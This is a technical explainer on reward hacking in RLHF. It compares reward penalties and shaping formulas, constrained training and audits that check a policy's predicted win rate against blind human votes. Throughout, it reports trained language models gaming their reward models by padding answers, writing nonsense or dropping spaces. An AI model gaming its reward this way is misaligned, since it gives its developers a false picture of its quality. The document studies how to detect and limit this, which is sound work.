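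Using best-of-n well requires a good choice of n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this turning point using a sample of responses that have both reward model scores and trustworthy ones. A developer could get the trustworthy scores from human readers and so choose n with less guesswork.

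### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers harm that the score misses, but not the loss of benefits that it misses. Some ordinary human behavior may do good that no scorer detects, and a quantilizer might lose that good while keeping the hidden harm it balances. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* considers several cases and finds that only plain imitation has a guarantee if hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large. Losing hidden benefits seems a greater concern for an AI that acts in the world over long periods than for one that summarizes Reddit posts.

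Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If q is 0.1 and the policy picks two responses separately, a harmful combination of the two can become 100 times as likely. Quantilizing every token would be far worse, since even a q of 0.5 could make a harmful 20-token sequence about a million times as likely. The method therefore has to rank whole responses, and ideally whole conversations when they are long.

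The most serious limitation is that developers can't sample unlimited responses from people, so they would have to approximate the ordinary distribution with a language model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them a small probability. A policy trained for reward can then make these actions much more likely while staying close to the imitator.

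Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns an idealized imitator and the KL penalty, and shows that more training data helps only extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a policy with the language model Mixtral as the imitator, and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice. Differences between the imitator and the people it imitates also affect quantilization. If people never give a certain harmful answer but the imitator gives it once in 1,000 responses, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could give it once in 100. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version existed when they wrote.

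A developer with five human-written answers to each prompt could avoid using the imitator by choosing the highest-scoring answer. Each writer's answer is then at most five times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, so the guarantee is relative to real people. But this only produces training examples, and a policy that learns from them is again an imitator.

The KL penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Because this penalty is logarithmic, making a response a hundred times as likely adds only 4.6 times β. A chi-squared penalty grows with the probability ratio itself, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily and brings the policy closer to the strict limit of a quantilizer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested both penalties in five environments and found that the chi-squared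 penalty often prevented reward hacking better. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a guarantee for a training method that uses a chi-squared penalty. The guarantee requires the training data to cover the kind of responses that the best policy would give, but not those of every possible policy.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corrects the scores instead of matching their distribution to the human one. It uses best-of-n sampling but subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that a separate model, trained on typical responses, identifies as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar response therefore needs a much higher original score to be selected, while a familiar one can outscore the human reference without a penalty.

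## Limiting the reward for scoring above a reference

Squared-distance matching penalizes a policy for scoring higher than human-written text, even when readers prefer the policy's text. A gentler approach still rewards higher scores, but each extra point adds less reward once the score passes a reference. Most methods of this kind take the reference score from the starting model's responses, not from human-written ones. The formulas work with either, but the choice affects how the policy learns.

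### Four formulas

The simplest limit is a hard ceiling, which pays for every point up to c and nothing after that:

reward = min(r, c)

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smoother limit, which they call Preference as Reward:

reward = sigmoid( r − r_ref )

r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the reference. It can't exceed 1, so each extra point of score adds less reward as the score rises above the reference.

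Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of the same probability:

reward = log sigmoid( r − r_ref )

They arrive at this formula by defining a good response as one that a labeller would prefer to the reference. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives each response a probability proportional to

P_start(response) × P(labeller prefers response to reference)^(1/β)

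Suppose labellers would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, few readers would notice the difference between the two responses. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01.

The last formula, from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtracts the average score of several baseline responses to the prompt:

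reward = r − average score of the baseline responses

The table gives the reward for a response at different distances from the reference. The reference scores 0 and the ceiling is the same in every column, so that the columns can be compared.

| Points above the reference | Hard ceiling | Preference as Reward | Log-sigmoid | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | −4 |
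| −2 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 4 |

The policy learns from differences between rewards, so it matters more what the next point is worth:

| Points above the reference | Hard ceiling | Preference as Reward | Log-sigmoid | Contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1 |
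| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The contrastive reward increases by the same amount for every additional point of score, so it doesn't limit the reward for scoring above the reference. Subtracting the baseline, like zeroing, leaves the best policy unchanged. With a human reference as the baseline, the contrastive reward is the reference gap, and the policy would learn to make that gap as large as possible.

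Shen and colleagues nevertheless report that it helped. On 100 prompts that test harmlessness, evaluators preferred the contrastive policy's response 32% of the time and an ordinary PPO policy's 15% of the time, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 judged first, and three annotators voted only where it declared a tie or changed its answer when the responses were swapped. The gain may come from less noisy updates. It may also come from the multiplier that the researchers used to scale the contrastive reward back to the size of the original, which changes the relative weight of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues tested subtraction without the log-sigmoid and found no improvement over raw scores.

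### How much protection the curves give

The earlier example of the plain answer (2 points) and the padded one (7 points) shows how the limits differ. The starting model pads 10% of the time. If the human reference scores 2, the best policy pads this often:

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score or contrastive reward | 94% | 100% |
| Log-sigmoid | 18% | 99% |
| Preference as Reward | 15% | 94% |
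| Hard ceiling at the human score | 10% | 10% |

Both curves remove most of the incentive to pad when the KL penalty is strong. They hardly help when it is weak, because the padded answer still gets slightly more reward than the plain one and the penalty barely restrains the policy. Fu and colleagues set β at only 0.005. In theory, their optimal policy would therefore still favor the highest-scoring answers on almost every prompt, so any benefit has to come from slowing the policy's shift toward those answers during training.

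Only the hard ceiling rewards the two answers equally. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested a cap of this kind and found that it reduced reward hacking but gave acceptable responses the same reward as clearly better ones. The resulting policy was sometimes worse than one trained on the raw score.

A single ceiling for all prompts is also a problem because scores on different prompts aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt, which did worse than no transformation. Taking the limit from a response to the same prompt avoids comparing scores across prompts.

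### Putting a human reference into the formula

Fu and colleagues sample ten reference responses per prompt from the starting model and average the ten probabilities. Shen and colleagues sample up to five. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses and use the 85th percentile of the responses' scores, which is about one standard deviation above average if the scores follow a bell curve. For harmlessness, they use variations on the sentence "I can't answer that", so a good response only has to be less harmful than a refusal.

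When the references come from the starting model, a policy trained with Preference as Reward begins with a gap near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. With human references, the sigmoid is steepest at the human level instead. A policy that starts 4 points below that level would gain only 0.03 in reward for its first point of improvement, compared with 0.23 if it started at the human level. It would learn very slowly, even though it has the most to learn. Rita and colleagues' summarization experiment came close to this case. Their starting model averaged 0.45 and the demonstrations 4.14, and on a prompt with that gap the sigmoid is about a tenth as steep as at its center.

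The log-sigmoid avoids this problem because it is almost a straight line below the reference. A policy that scores 4 points below the reference gains 0.97 in transformed reward for its next point. But this also means the log-sigmoid barely limits the reward there, so the policy can freely exploit the reward model until it nears the reference. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a reference that is good, within the model's reach, and in a range where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Expert writing meets the first condition but may fail the other two.

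If the policy starts out scoring 4 points above the human references, both curves are nearly flat. Higher scores then add little reward, so training barely pushes the policy to exploit the reward model or to improve, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Training would stall even if the policy scored higher only because the references were weak or the scorer was biased, so developers should compare the starting model with the human references before choosing a curve.

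References from a weak starting model cause the opposite problem. In Rita and colleagues' experiment, the starting model scored 0.45 and the demonstrations scored 4.14. If the references came from the starting model, a policy that had reached 4.14 would already earn a reward of 0.976 out of 1, and scoring one point higher would add only 0.015. The reward would flatten by the time the policy matched the demonstrations, because the policy would already score far above the references. With a human reference, the reward would still rise steeply at that score.

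When the references are human-written, the training reward sigmoid(r − r_ref), averaged over prompts, is also the predicted win rate against human writers. A developer can track it during training and compare it with blind votes at any checkpoint.

Fu and colleagues found that one reference per prompt worked as well as ten, but all ten came from the same model. Different people's writing varies more than samples from one model, so it might be worth paying several writers for each prompt. In the invented example of the beach post, averaging over all five writers would give the policy a reward of 0.75, while using a single reference would give between 0.45 and 0.94, depending on who wrote it.

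Human references could also keep a policy from trading one quality for another. Wang and colleagues add the log-sigmoid rewards from separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness. If one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other, their raw scores have the same sum, but the log-sigmoid makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. A policy that was less accurate than people could not easily compensate by being far more fluent.

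### Tests of Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues compared these methods by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses, then trained it with PPO for one pass over the prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, it compared each policy's responses with the starting model's, and the win rates below are adjusted for response length. On MT-Bench, it scored responses from 0 to 10.

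| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw score, standardized with its running mean and SD | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Raw score, clipped to its running mean ± 1 SD | 0% | 1.26 |

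The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. It wrote more than twice as much as the starting model, and much of its output was nonsense. When a user asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, one such policy began its response with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

Min–max scaling is the most informative comparison. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so the reward stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't flatten near a reference. It came within 4 points of Preference as Reward, which suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping rewards small. Because all the policies had the same β, small rewards also made the KL penalty relatively stronger. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores improved the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect.

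The shape of the curve seems to matter more in longer training. During a second pass over the prompts, win rates began to fall for min–max scaling and the averaged reward model, while Preference as Reward held its win rate. Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed, probably because its limit moved. The limit follows a running mean that rises with the policy's own scores, whereas a human reference stays fixed.

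The poor result for the log-sigmoid conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that it beat raw scores at every distance from the starting model. They tried several values of β for each reward and judged the responses with a larger reward model and with the language model PaLM 2. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid also relied less on two shortcuts, writing lists and telling the user to see a professional. The later comparison used a single small β, which may have put the log-sigmoid at a disadvantage. The log-sigmoid also has no limit on its penalties for low scores, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large positive or negative rewards destabilize PPO's value function.

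These win rates come from the end of training, when the unshaped policy was far past its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy near its peak for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The evidence from human readers is limited. Two of the researchers compared 200 responses from policies at various stages of training with the starting model's responses, on a set of conversations with an AI assistant. One preferred the policy's response 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, while GPT-5-nano preferred it 68.5% of the time. These similar rates support using automatic judges, but the two researchers saw no responses from policies trained on raw scores.

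The effect also depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero under raw scores, and Preference as Reward prevented this. The benefit was smaller with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value function and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under raw scores but ended near 62% with Preference as Reward. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, ending at 84% versus 81%.

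Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the missing value function, which leaves less to stabilize. The arithmetic of GRPO offers another explanation. It subtracts the average reward of each group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group SD

Suppose a group has two responses, 4 and 5 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.01, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the difference exactly what it would have been with raw scores. The match is less exact in larger groups, but GRPO still largely undoes the limit whenever all the responses score far above the reference. A hard ceiling would still work, because identical rewards remain identical after this step.

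The reward model's own predictions were also a warning sign. The predicted preference for the policy over the starting model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts at first, but the match weakened once the prediction passed about 0.8, equivalent to a lead of 1.4 points. With human references, the match might weaken at a different level, so a developer would have to measure that level again.

### A fixed reference answer in Echo-N1

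A reference can delay exploitation without preventing it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this in *Echo-N1* when they trained an emotional-support chatbot against WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model. One version of the training used WorldPM's raw score as the reward, and the other used the probability, according to WorldPM, that the chatbot's response was better than a fixed reference answer.

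With raw scores, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples. Reward and response length rose sharply together because WorldPM favored long answers, having been trained on pairs in which the better answer was usually longer. With reference answers, hacking began after about 4,000 samples, and reward and length rose more smoothly. Using reference answers didn't remove the bias, since a padded response was still more likely than a short one to score above the reference.

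Language models wrote those answers, which Zhang and colleagues took from the preferred responses in their preference data. Human annotators wrote the conversations, but models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated several answers to each, scored them and rewrote the weaker ones. The annotators then checked the first stage of this work. The experiment therefore supports using a fixed reference, but it can't show whether a human-written one would delay reward hacking longer.

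Replacing the probability with a yes or no delayed reward hacking further. The policy earns 1 if its response beats the reference and 0 otherwise, so winning by a wider margin earns nothing extra. The policy can't learn from this reward if it never wins. For their final model, which used a different judge, Zhang and colleagues chose reference answers that Gemini had rated 3 out of 5, and dropped prompts on which the policy already won easily. Expert human answers could be too hard to beat at first, so a developer might have to start with weaker ones.

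### Stopping at the measured peak

All these methods assume that the reference's score is a sensible point at which to start limiting the reward. Constrained RLHF instead measures where a higher score stops helping. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested it by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line in transcripts of everyday conversations.

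Two scorers compared this line with the one the person had actually said. METEOR measures overlap in wording, including synonyms. The intent scorer gives 1 if both lines do the same kind of thing, such as asking a question, and 0 if they don't. The method has three steps:

1. Train several policies to maximize one score or the other without a KL penalty, and evaluate their true quality along the way.
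2. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two scores, and find its highest point. This gives a target for each score, here 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while its average scores meet the targets.

In the third step, each scorer has a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the average score is below its target and falls while the average is above it. If the weight becomes negative, lowering that score increases the policy's reward. This resembles squared-distance matching, but the target applies only to the average. Two responses, one 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low, would average out to the target, whereas squared-distance matching would penalize both heavily.

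Policies trained this way reached higher quality than those trained with ordinary PPO, and they held up better when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. A version that maximized the scores and used the targets only as upper limits did less well than one that held the scores at the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable training.

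Their "true quality" was an average of six automatic measures, three of overlap with the human-written line and three of variety in wording. They chose these measures to produce overoptimization, not to predict what readers would prefer. The experiment shows that the method can find where this average peaks and keep it there, but not that readers would put the peak in the same place.

It also shows that quality can peak far from the human score. The human line always gets 1 for intent because the scorer compares it with itself, yet quality peaked at an intent score of 0.48. Using the human score as the target would have meant optimizing the policy well past its best point. This is an extreme case, since a different person's reply to the same conversation would probably also score well below 1.

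An ordinary reward model doesn't compare responses with the human text, so the human score has no such automatic advantage. The peak can fall above or below the human score. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred some policies' summaries to the human references, so quality can keep rising beyond the human level. A weaker policy might learn to pad its responses before it learns to write as well as a person, which would put its peak below the human score. The peak can also move when the policy or scorer changes. In the conversation experiment, it even moved when the two scores were considered together instead of separately.

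Finding the peak takes a lot of work because somebody has to judge quality throughout training. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find their targets. They also tried a search that adjusted the targets during a single run, twice as long as usual. This search got strong results with much less computation, but it sometimes settled on a lower peak than the best one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model built from a language model, using a gold reward model to locate the peak several times and keeping the most cautious estimate.

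A human reference costs less and is available before training starts, but it only gives a guess at where the peak lies. Developers can correct that guess with blind votes on a few checkpoints. For example, if readers' preference for the policy stops growing once it scores 1.5 points above the human references, a developer can place the ceiling or the center of the curve accordingly. Recording the peak as a gap from the reference score, rather than as a raw score, also makes it easier to reuse on new prompts.

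## Auditing a trained policy against the human reference

Whether or not the reward was limited during training, a developer still has to check that a trained policy's scores reflect what readers value. An audit does this by comparing the policy's predicted and observed win rates against human references. If the observed rate is much lower, the policy has raised its score in ways that readers don't value. A score above the human reference is much weaker evidence of exploitation, because many sound policies also score above it.

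### Predicted and observed win rates

The audit needs prompts that played no part in training, each with a human reference. It has five steps:

1. The policy answers every prompt, with the same settings that its users will get.
2. The reward model scores both responses to each prompt, which gives the reference gaps.
3. The developer averages the sigmoids of the gaps to get the predicted win rate.
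4. Blind readers choose between the two responses to a random sample of the prompts, shown in random order, which gives the observed win rate.
5. The developer subtracts the observed rate from the predicted one, then repeats the audit for other checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy from different points in training.

Suppose a policy answers 400 prompts, and its score gaps over the reference follow a bell curve with an average of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 2.0 (the figures are invented). The sigmoid of 1.5 is 82%, but the predicted win rate, which averages the sigmoids of the individual gaps, is only about 72%. Large leads raise that average little, while deficits lower it a lot. Counting the prompts on which the policy outscores the reference would give 77%, because a count treats a lead of 0.1 the same as a lead of 4.

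Readers then compare the responses to 200 of the prompts and choose the policy's 55% of the time. The standard error of this figure is

√( 0.55 × 0.45 / 200 ) = 3.5 percentage points

The 17-point shortfall is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for the predicted rate's own sampling error of about 1.4 points reduces the gap to about 4.5 standard errors.

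A more sensitive test compares each vote with the probability for that prompt:

z = sum of (p − vote) / √( sum of p × (1 − p) )

Here p is the predicted probability that a reader chooses the policy's response, and the vote is 1 if the reader does and 0 otherwise. If the predictions were correct, z would usually lie between −2 and 2. In the example it is between 6 and 7, because the test takes into account that some prompts should be easy wins and others close calls.

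The policy in this example still beats the human references slightly more often than it loses to them. The shortfall shows that the scorer exaggerates the policy's lead, which is a different matter from the policy writing worse than people. Other checkpoints show how the exaggeration arose:

| Checkpoint | Average gap | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.5 | 42% | 41% | 1 point |
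| Early | 0.5 | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| Middle | 1.5 | 72% | 55% | 17 points |
| Late | 2.5 | 82% | 38% | 44 points |

Judging by the average gap, progress appears steady from start to finish. The votes alone can't distinguish the early checkpoint from the middle one, since a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The shortfall clearly distinguishes them, so a developer can use it as a warning before the writing has become noticeably worse.

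### Other causes of a shortfall

The table should include the starting model so that readers can see what was wrong before training. A scorer biased against human writing would produce a shortfall for that model too, so only the growth in the shortfall since then can be an effect of training.

An exaggerated spread of scores is harder to spot this way. If all of a scorer's differences are twice as large as they should be, its predictions near 50% barely change, but its predicted win rate for a policy with a large lead is too high. Halving every gap in the example would lower the middle checkpoint's predicted win rate from 72% to 65%, so an exaggerated spread could account for 7 of the 17 points unless the developer has already corrected it.

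The readers can also cause a shortfall. The Bradley–Terry probabilities already allow for the usual disagreement among the labellers whose choices trained the reward model, so the audit should use similar people with similar instructions. If a fifth of the votes were random clicks, a true win rate of 72% would be measured as about 68%. Even careful readers disagree, as the two researchers who checked policies for Fu and colleagues agreed on 78% of the comparisons, and the researchers in the project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on about 73%.

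Repeated audits raise the risk of a false alarm. A developer who tests 20 sound checkpoints and flags any result that chance would produce 5% of the time will flag one on average. The developer can check a flagged result by collecting fresh votes on new prompts. Fresh votes are also needed to fairly measure the checkpoint with the highest observed win rate, because luck will have contributed to its selection.

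### Early evidence that the two rates diverge

Stiennon and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in their overoptimization experiment, in which labellers compared policies' summaries with the human references. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model's predicted preference for their summaries kept rising, while the labellers' actual preference rose and then fell. The experiment used an earlier reward model than the one used to train the project's best policies, so it doesn't show where the labellers' preference would peak with the final reward model.

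The same project found that a scorer can become less accurate when the text it scores changes. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the starting models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policies trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on the trained policies' summaries.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the divergence more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the labellers with a gold reward model. This 6-billion-parameter model came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

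They also put the scores on a common scale, because each reward model's own scale is arbitrary. They set the starting model's average to 0 under every reward model and rescaled each proxy so that its probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. Subtracting a policy's gold score from its proxy score therefore gives the amount by which its actual reward fell short of the predicted reward.

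The proxy scores kept climbing with training. The gold scores followed this curve:

gold score = d × ( α − β × log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling followed a similar curve with d in place of log d. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

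The first curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero, and is rather flat near the peak. At 1.5 times the peak distance, a policy keeps 89% of its maximum gain, and at twice the distance it keeps 61%. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so the shortfall becomes large while quality has barely dropped, much as in the invented table.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but didn't measurably raise the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. This last result may depend on the training settings.

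Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, only three quarters of any rise in score reflects better quality on average, so a policy that gains 2 points improves by 1.5. Under these conditions, quality never falls as the score rises, so a declining observed win rate needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into text unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data but no better outside it.

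*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a remedy based on the same explanation. The method periodically retrains the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. It requires no new labels, but each retraining changes the reward model, so a developer using the method would have to rescore the human references every time.

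Comparing a proxy with the gold model is convenient, but it doesn't measure how far the gold model itself differs from human judgment. Experiments that compare policies with human references are therefore a useful complement, even when the judge is a machine.

The two overoptimized runs by Huang and colleagues are such a case. Their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons with the human references, yet their training reward was higher than in the other runs, even after a KL penalty that must have subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points at divergences of about 50 and 85. One of the two policies learned to leave out the spaces between words and began a summary with "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

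This is clearly bad, even without a blind vote. But the 20% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the judge was a GPT model, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models had agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of ordinary comparisons, compared with 73 to 77% for the larger reward models. Part of the disagreement therefore existed before any policy was trained.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare answers from such policies with the human answers in a dataset, and treated the win rate as the gold score. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in win rate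 and may have made it worse.

### Whether the curves hold for newer scorers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with current systems. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a policy can usefully move from its starting model, given the number of comparisons behind the scorer. Their theoretical limit is

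gain in quality ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among ordinary responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Up to a point, moving further helps in proportion to the square root of K, as Gao and colleagues had found. Past that point, the comparisons contain no further information for the policy to use.

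The limit set by the data rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 92,858 comparisons, which would support a divergence of about 12 even if every response suited every prompt. The two failed runs reached 50 and 85. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the possible gain by only 9%. These figures are rough, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of all others, whereas a real reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones. Reinforcement learning also diverges more than other methods for the same improvement.

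Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the starting model's responses, but not PPO. In their experiments, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold scores. A developer can use the formula to estimate roughly when to start auditing more often. It can't replace the audit, because nobody knows p or σ for a real task and the formula doesn't predict how badly a policy declines after its peak.

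Many newer scorers are language models that compare two texts and pick the better one, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such judges to train policies that write short stories. Its 32-billion-parameter gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and matched 79% of held-out votes.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1808 to 1971 according to the judge that trained it, but fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold judge. The two scales are separate, but the differences within each imply that the training judge would pick the later policy's story over the earlier policy's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge only about 15%. The pattern from 2020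 therefore also appears with a very different kind of scorer.

Ratings of single checkpoints are noisy. The same policy's gold rating fell from 577 at step 450 to 501 ten steps later, while the rating of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge rose from 414 to 542 over the same ten steps. A developer should therefore look at several neighbouring checkpoints before concluding that quality has started to decline. Quality also doesn't always decline. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with PPO on raw scores, its reward and win rate both improved throughout training.

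A policy still needs an audit when its reward model is highly accurate on a test set. Raychev and colleagues saved their reasoning judge at several stages of its training, and a version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality. For PPO, accuracy also predicted policy quality less well when the test prompts differed from those used to judge the policies. An audit should therefore use prompts like those the policy will receive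 in use.

### What a score above people is worth as an alarm

Treating every policy that outscores people as a suspect, without using the votes, works badly. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trained policies exploit the scorer and the other 800 are sound. Suppose also that 95% of the exploiting policies and 80% of the sound ones score above the human reference, and that the audit finds a clear shortfall in 80% of the exploiting policies and 10% of the sound ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

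| Result | Exploiting policies | Sound policies | Chance that such a policy is exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Scores above the human reference | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| Above, and the audit finds a shortfall | 152 | 64 | 70% |
| Above, and the audit finds no shortfall | 38 | 576 | 6% |
| Scores below the human reference | 10 | 160 | 6% |

If a policy outscores people, the probability that it is exploiting the reward model rises only from 20% to 23%. About 95% of exploiting policies outscore people, but so do 80% of sound ones, and the size of the change depends on the ratio of those rates. The shortfall raises the probability much more because it appears in 80% of exploiting policies and only 10% of sound ones.

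The alarm would be more useful if sound policies rarely outscored people. If only 20% of them did, a score above the human reference would raise the probability that a policy is unsound to 54%. This could happen when the policy is weak or when experts wrote the references. As policies improve, more of the sound ones outscore the reference, and the alarm becomes less useful unless the developer also uses better references.

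The calculation assumes that, among sound policies, those above the human reference are no more likely to show a shortfall than those below it, and that the same is true among exploiting policies. This may not hold, because a biased scorer can cause both a high score and a shortfall. The second result would then add less evidence than the table suggests. Even at 70%, three in ten flagged policies are sound, so a flag is a reason to look for the cause before deciding whether to discard the policy.

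### Exploitation that an audit can miss

Ten of the imaginary exploiting policies score below the human reference and never set off the alarm. A weak policy can learn to pad its answers long before it writes as well as a person. Suppose its gaps average −1 point, with the same standard deviation of 2.0 as before. Its predicted win rate is then 35%. If readers choose its responses only 20% of the time, the shortfall of 15 percentage points reveals a problem that developers would miss if they looked only at the score. Developers should therefore collect votes at low scores too.

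*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early exploitation can start. The project trained a language model on legal reasoning with GRPO and tested its accuracy on 84 held-out questions:

| Training step (of 476) | KL divergence | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.001 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 33% |

Accuracy dropped by a third within the first tenth of training, when the policy had barely moved from its starting model, so a limit on the KL divergence would not have caught the drop. With only 84 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points, but a later test on 320 questions confirmed the decline. Training had turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The project had no human-written answers to score, so it doesn't show what they would have scored.

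A policy's score can also fall back after the policy has exploited the reward model. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on raw scores with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, its average score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. Training then broke down, and the score dropped to about 1.7. A developer who looked only at the final score would have seen that the policy was poor, but not that it had earlier exploited the reward model.

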